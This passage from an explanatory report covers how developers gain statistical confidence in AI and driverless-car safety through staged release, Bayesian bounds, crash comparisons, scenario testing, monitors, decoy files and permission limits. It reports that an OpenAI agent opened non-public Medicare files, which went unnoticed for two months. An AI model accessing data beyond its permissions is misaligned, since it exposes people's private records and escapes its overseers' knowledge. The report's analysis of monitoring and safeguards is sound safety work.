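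Designers can address this by making a pass expire when the system becomes much more capable, as METR's template does by requiring a new evaluation after a fourfold increase in effective computing power. They can also add new kinds of failure to the benchmark and start each one at the lowest stage. An agent might then have years of tests showing four nines of reliability against hateful replies, but not yet have shown two nines against deleting a customer's files. A developer that published only the first figure would mislead buyers about what the agent can safely do.

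## Releasing a system in stages and learning from its use

A test at the five-nines stage takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. A product with a million queries a day handles that many in about seven hours. Its users also supply the real mix of inputs, which test designers struggle to copy. A model is also much less likely to classify their queries as a test. But a failure can now hurt someone, so many developers begin with a small release and expand it if nothing goes wrong.

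How fast a system's use can safely expand depends on how much a record without failures proves. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) show how to calculate this in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*. In their method, confidence bootstrapping, limited confidence in a system justifies limited use, and a failure-free period then justifies more use.

### The least favourable starting belief

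If every failure rate seems equally likely beforehand, a system that has run without failure has only about an even chance of running for as long again without one. A developer who has checked the system carefully usually has reason to expect better, but can rarely justify a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate.

Conservative Bayesian inference avoids the problem because it requires much less input. In the simplest version, the developer states only how confident they are that the system is free of the failure in question, such as 90%. The method then assigns the other 10% to whichever failure rate above zero gives the worst forecast.

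Let P be the prior confidence that the failure can't happen. If it can, let q be its probability in each use, and let x = (1 − q)^n be the chance that the flawed system gets through n uses without failing. After n clean uses, the chance that the next n are also clean is

R = [P + (1 − P)·x²] / [P + (1 − P)·x].

The numerator is the probability of 2n clean uses, and the denominator is the probability of n. If q is high, a flawed system would almost certainly have failed already. If q is very low, it will probably get through the next n uses too. The worst case lies in between, and setting the derivative of R to zero finds it:

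x = √P / (1 + √P), which gives R = 2√P / (1 + √P).

For P = 0.9, R is 97.4%. Spreading the remaining 10% over several failure rates can't make it any lower.

With 1,000 clean uses, the worst value of q is about one in 1,400. A system with that flaw has a 49% chance of getting through the first 1,000 uses without failing, so the clean record lowers the probability of a flaw from 10% to 5.1%. A flawed system then has a 51% chance of failing in the next 1,000 uses, so the overall chance of a failure in that period is 51% of 5.1%, or 2.6%. The guarantee is the same for a thousand uses or a billion, as long as the future period is no longer than the past one.

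The result depends heavily on the starting confidence.

| Prior confidence that the failure can't happen | Guaranteed chance of n more clean uses | Guaranteed chance of 10n more |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.7% | 99.3% |
| 90% | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| 50% | 82.8% | 59.6% |
| 10% | 48.1% | 15.7% |

In the last column, the guarantee is only slightly higher than the prior confidence.

### What could justify 90% confidence

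Zhao and colleagues suggest basing initial confidence that a system has no safety faults on the fraction of similar systems that passed similar checks and turned out to have none after long use. Simulated operation without failures can then raise that confidence. A confidence of 90% is most plausible for a simple subsystem, such as one that brakes when a laser sensor detects an obstacle ahead.

Expensive development and checking do not by themselves make a system reliable. Bishop and colleagues point out that the early Space Shuttle software had a one in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of the Ariane 5's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

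It is hard to argue that a language model's failure rate is exactly zero, because the model gives some probability to almost any response. A zero failure rate is more believable when something outside the model prevents the failure. For example, an agent can't delete a customer's files if its account doesn't have permission to delete them, provided the permissions work.

The method also accepts a weaker belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than some small limit L. For equal periods of past and future use, the guarantee becomes

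(1 − L)^n · 2√P / (1 + √P).

With a limit of one in 10 million on the failure rate, 100,000 clean uses guarantee a 96.4% chance that the next 100,000 will be clean. But 10 million clean uses guarantee only a 36% chance that the next 10 million will be clean. The formula treats the system as if it failed at the limiting rate, however good its record becomes. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that this forecast is too pessimistic to be useful, and that the developer would need separate evidence to justify a lower limit.

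In the simplest version, a single failure removes all confidence, because it proves that the system was not free of the failure. Bishop and colleagues think this is reasonable early on. If a car should have fewer than one serious accident in 100 million kilometres and has one in its first 100,000, its operator should be alarmed. The calculation also assumes that the system and how it is used don't change. After an update, the old record still counts only if the developer can show that the new version is no worse.

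### How fast a release can grow

Bishop and colleagues use the term "confidence horizon" for the amount of future use that a clean record supports at a chosen confidence. If the prior confidence is 92% and the developer wants 95% confidence in a clean future, the horizon is five times the past use. If the number of vehicles stays constant, two clean months then support another ten months of use.

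The horizon is shorter if the fleet grows. When a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, total use grows with the square of the time since production began. The horizon ends when total use reaches six times its present level, which happens when that time has grown by a factor of √6, or about 2.45. After one clean year, the horizon is about 1.45 years. If the company quadruples production after five years, its horizon immediately drops from 7.2 years to 4.5.

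In another example, a company runs five vehicles for two years and then adds ten a month, which cuts the horizon to about 10 months. If it adds only three a month for the first year, the horizon never falls below about 15 months. So a developer worried about the risk can slow the expansion instead of stopping it.

A successful AI product may grow much faster than a fleet of vehicles. If its use doubles every month, total use grows sixfold in 2.6 months. The horizon then stays at 2.6 months, no matter how many months have passed without a failure.

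### The record of driverless cars

Driverless cars are the most developed case of staged release. Waymo opened its taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and later expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compares Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025, with those of human drivers on the same types of road in the same places.

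At intersections, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury-causing crashes with other vehicles (confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer crashes that set off an airbag (76% to 98%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly less frequent. None of the 11 crash types showed a significant increase, although a small increase in a rare type could have gone undetected.

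These comparisons come from Waymo's own research, but an independent study found broadly similar results. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, an American road safety research institute, reports that over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes that people would normally report to the police than human drivers did, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall reduction varied from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where there was less data, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

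How much safer Waymo's cars appear than human drivers depends heavily on the human benchmark. On Waymo's figures up to June 2026, human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's rate in San Francisco is 0.67, which is 90% below the local benchmark but would be only 66% below Phoenix's. *Waymo research* (Awan, 2026) describes two further peer-reviewed studies by the company on how time and location affect crash risk. Waymo also raises its human benchmark to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Without that adjustment, its overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

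Evidence about deaths takes the longest to collect because deaths are the rarest outcome. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles. It reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, a 95% reduction, which implies about three such crashes instead of 58. This is strong evidence that Waymo has fewer severe crashes overall, but it doesn't establish a lower death rate.

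At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would be involved in about three deaths over the same distance. That distance is just short of the 275 million miles they required even if there were no deaths. Deaths that were not Waymo's fault would count too, since these comparisons include crashes regardless of blame. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes one such death from September 2025, in which a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was struck by another car. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

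Before Waymo releases new software, it uses a safety case to decide whether the software is safe enough. A safety case is a structured argument supported by test results and other evidence. These road results come later and show whether those decisions were sound.

### Choosing the dangerous situations

Much of the evidence available before release comes from scenario-based testing. Engineers create a situation, such as a child running into the road, in a simulator or on a test track instead of waiting for it to happen in traffic. This saves a great deal of driving, but Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that engineers may cover every scenario on their list and still not know how often the car will crash or when they have tested enough.

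To estimate the failure rate, testers have to weight the results by how common each type of scenario is in real driving, as with categories of chatbot prompts. Zhao and colleagues add that tests of chosen scenarios don't always find the most important faults. An old study of large IBM systems found that over 60% of bugs would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of normal operation, so fixing many of them would barely improve safety.

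Suppose there are 100 types of scenario, and a fault makes the car fail in 10% of scenarios of one type. Engineers can run 1,000 tests, either ten of each type or all drawn at random from real driving.

| How common the faulty type is in real driving | Chance that ten tests of each type miss the fault | Chance that 1,000 random tests miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of scenarios | 35% | 90% |
| 10% of scenarios | 35% | 0.004% |

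Running the same number of tests for each situation works better than random driving when a fault affects an unusual situation, but random driving works much better when the fault affects a common one. Similarly, a chatbot benchmark with equal numbers of prompts for every hazard can miss a common fault that a sample of ordinary conversations would quickly reveal.

Simulation adds another source of error. In an invented example from Zhao and colleagues, a car drives 500 scenarios on real roads and has 17 near misses (3.4%), while a simulator produces 45 near misses in 2,000 scenarios (2.25%). The engineers want 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by no more than two percentage points. They reach only 83%, so they improve the simulator until they reach 95%.

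The engineers then run 50,000 simulated scenarios, which put the simulated rate between 2.7% and 3.0%. Allowing two percentage points either way for the simulator's inaccuracy gives an interval of 0.7% to 5.0% for the real rate. The original 500 road tests already gave about 1.8% to 5.0%, so the simulation adds almost nothing. Running more scenarios wouldn't help unless the engineers first measured the simulator's accuracy more precisely.

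### Limited releases of general AI systems

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages, starting with a limited set of organisations on 3 September 2026. It planned to add paying ChatGPT users and outside developers over the following days. It reserved Astra's full cybersecurity abilities for a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

OpenAI uses its cyber classifiers and its monitor for coding agents to watch for failures. For several GPT-5 models, it also had a language model judge real conversations after release.

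A few days of limited use can reveal a common failure before it reaches millions of people, but they can't do much to rule out a rare one. If the wider release involves 100 times as much use as the limited one, Bishop and colleagues' method requires the developer to have about 95% confidence before the limited release to support 95% confidence afterwards that the wider release will be free of failures.

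The first users also have to resemble the later ones. A record from companies with their own security staff may not apply to the general public, and selected testers are unlikely to include determined criminals. Restricting Astra's cyber abilities limits the damage strangers can do with them, but for the same reason it produces little evidence about what strangers would do without the restrictions.

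### Failures that nobody notices

A record that shows no failures is useful only if the operator would have noticed one. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people. OpenAI didn't learn of it until August, so anyone who checked the company's records in July would have counted that use as free of failures.

If operators notice a fraction d of failures, the 95% upper confidence bound after n uses with no known failure comes from

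(1 − d·p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / (d·n).

If the operator notices only a tenth of failures, a million uses with no observed failure support a bound of 30 failures per million instead of three. In conservative Bayesian inference, those million uses likewise count as only 100,000, so the next million is ten times as long as the effective record. With 90% prior confidence, the guaranteed probability of no failures in the next million uses falls from 97.4% to 92.7%.

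Operators rarely know d, but they can estimate it by planting known cases, such as an agent opening a decoy file it has no permission to read. Evaluators estimate a judge's sensitivity the same way. Kinds of failure that nobody thought to plant could still go unnoticed.

An operator that may take two months to discover a failure should also leave the latest two months out of the clean record. If use doubles every month, those two months contain three quarters of all use, so excluding them makes the upper bound on the failure rate four times as high. A developer that grows faster than it can discover failures is always relying on use that it hasn't properly checked, which is another reason to expand slowly.

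### Incident counts without a denominator

Outsiders usually know even less than the operator about a system's failure rate, because incident databases seldom record how much the system is used. If reported incidents double in a year while use triples, the failure rate has fallen by a third.

Driverless cars show that an incident count can be a poor measure of safety, even when reporting is compulsory. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) mentions 797 Waymo crashes in six months of federal records. Those records cover any physical contact with a vehicle, person or object, and Waymo estimates that 41% of its reported collisions changed a vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour.

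IIHS researchers reviewed 736 crashes from several companies and judged that people would probably have reported only 22% of them to the police. That 22% included 89 crashes involving Waymo, 50 involving Cruise and 10 involving Zoox. But only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so nobody can tell from these counts which company's cars crash most often per mile.

Counts can still show what kinds of failure occur. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for driverless cars and human drivers without using mileage, and states that this provides no information about crash rates. Similarly, file deletions might make up 30% of one coding agent's reported incidents and 10% of another's, but the first agent could delete files less often per task.

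A database also contains only the incidents that people notice and choose to report, so a company with better monitoring may look worse than its competitors. Publishing the number of tasks alongside the incidents would let readers calculate a rate, but regulators or auditors would also have to check how well each company looks for failures.

A good rate can also hide important details. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told reporters that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as public relations and play down unusual cases, according to Infobae. People investigating an incident need to know what happened, even if it was a one-in-a-million event.

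### When the first failure is too costly

Staged release makes sense only if society can tolerate the failures it might reveal. A 97.4% guarantee of no failures leaves a 2.6% chance of at least one. That risk is trivial if the failure is a rude reply, but accepting it would be reckless if the failure were usable help with a pandemic weapon.

The first stage is the most worrying because the system has no record of use without failures yet. If the developer starts with 90% confidence that the system has no flaw, and has no other evidence, the worst-case chance of a failure in that stage is 10%. Keeping the stage small doesn't reduce this worst case, since a flawed system might fail on its first use. It also doesn't limit the damage if a single user can turn a failure into a catastrophe. A developer that has published a model's weights can't withdraw the model when something goes wrong.

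For such failures, most of the confidence has to come from evidence gathered before release. Industries disagree about what that evidence should be. According to Bishop and colleagues, Western aviation regulators accept evidence of high-quality development practices and don't require statistical proof that software is free of dangerous design faults. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for both evidence of good development and independent checks, including statistical testing. Bishop and colleagues consider the nuclear approach more realistic, although it usually applies to systems that are only one of several layers of protection.

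They also see promise in safety monitors that are simple enough to verify thoroughly, especially where the surroundings are simple too. A driverless truck in a mine can stop whenever something blocks its path, whereas stopping on a public road may itself cause a crash. A monitor's effectiveness also depends on the mistakes its vehicle makes, so engineers can't measure it once and reuse the result for every vehicle.

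An AI developer can apply the same idea by limiting what an agent can do. For example, it could block the agent's internet access or require a person to approve every payment. Someone still has to check these limits, but they are easier to check than the behaviour of a large language model.

Developers can also use the dangerous answers their safeguards block to estimate how many get through, without waiting for a disaster. If a filter blocks 100 dangerous answers per million requests and misses 1% of such answers in tests, about one per million gets through. This estimate is too low if the filter misses a kind of answer that the tests left out, because those answers would appear in neither the count of blocked answers nor the measured miss rate.
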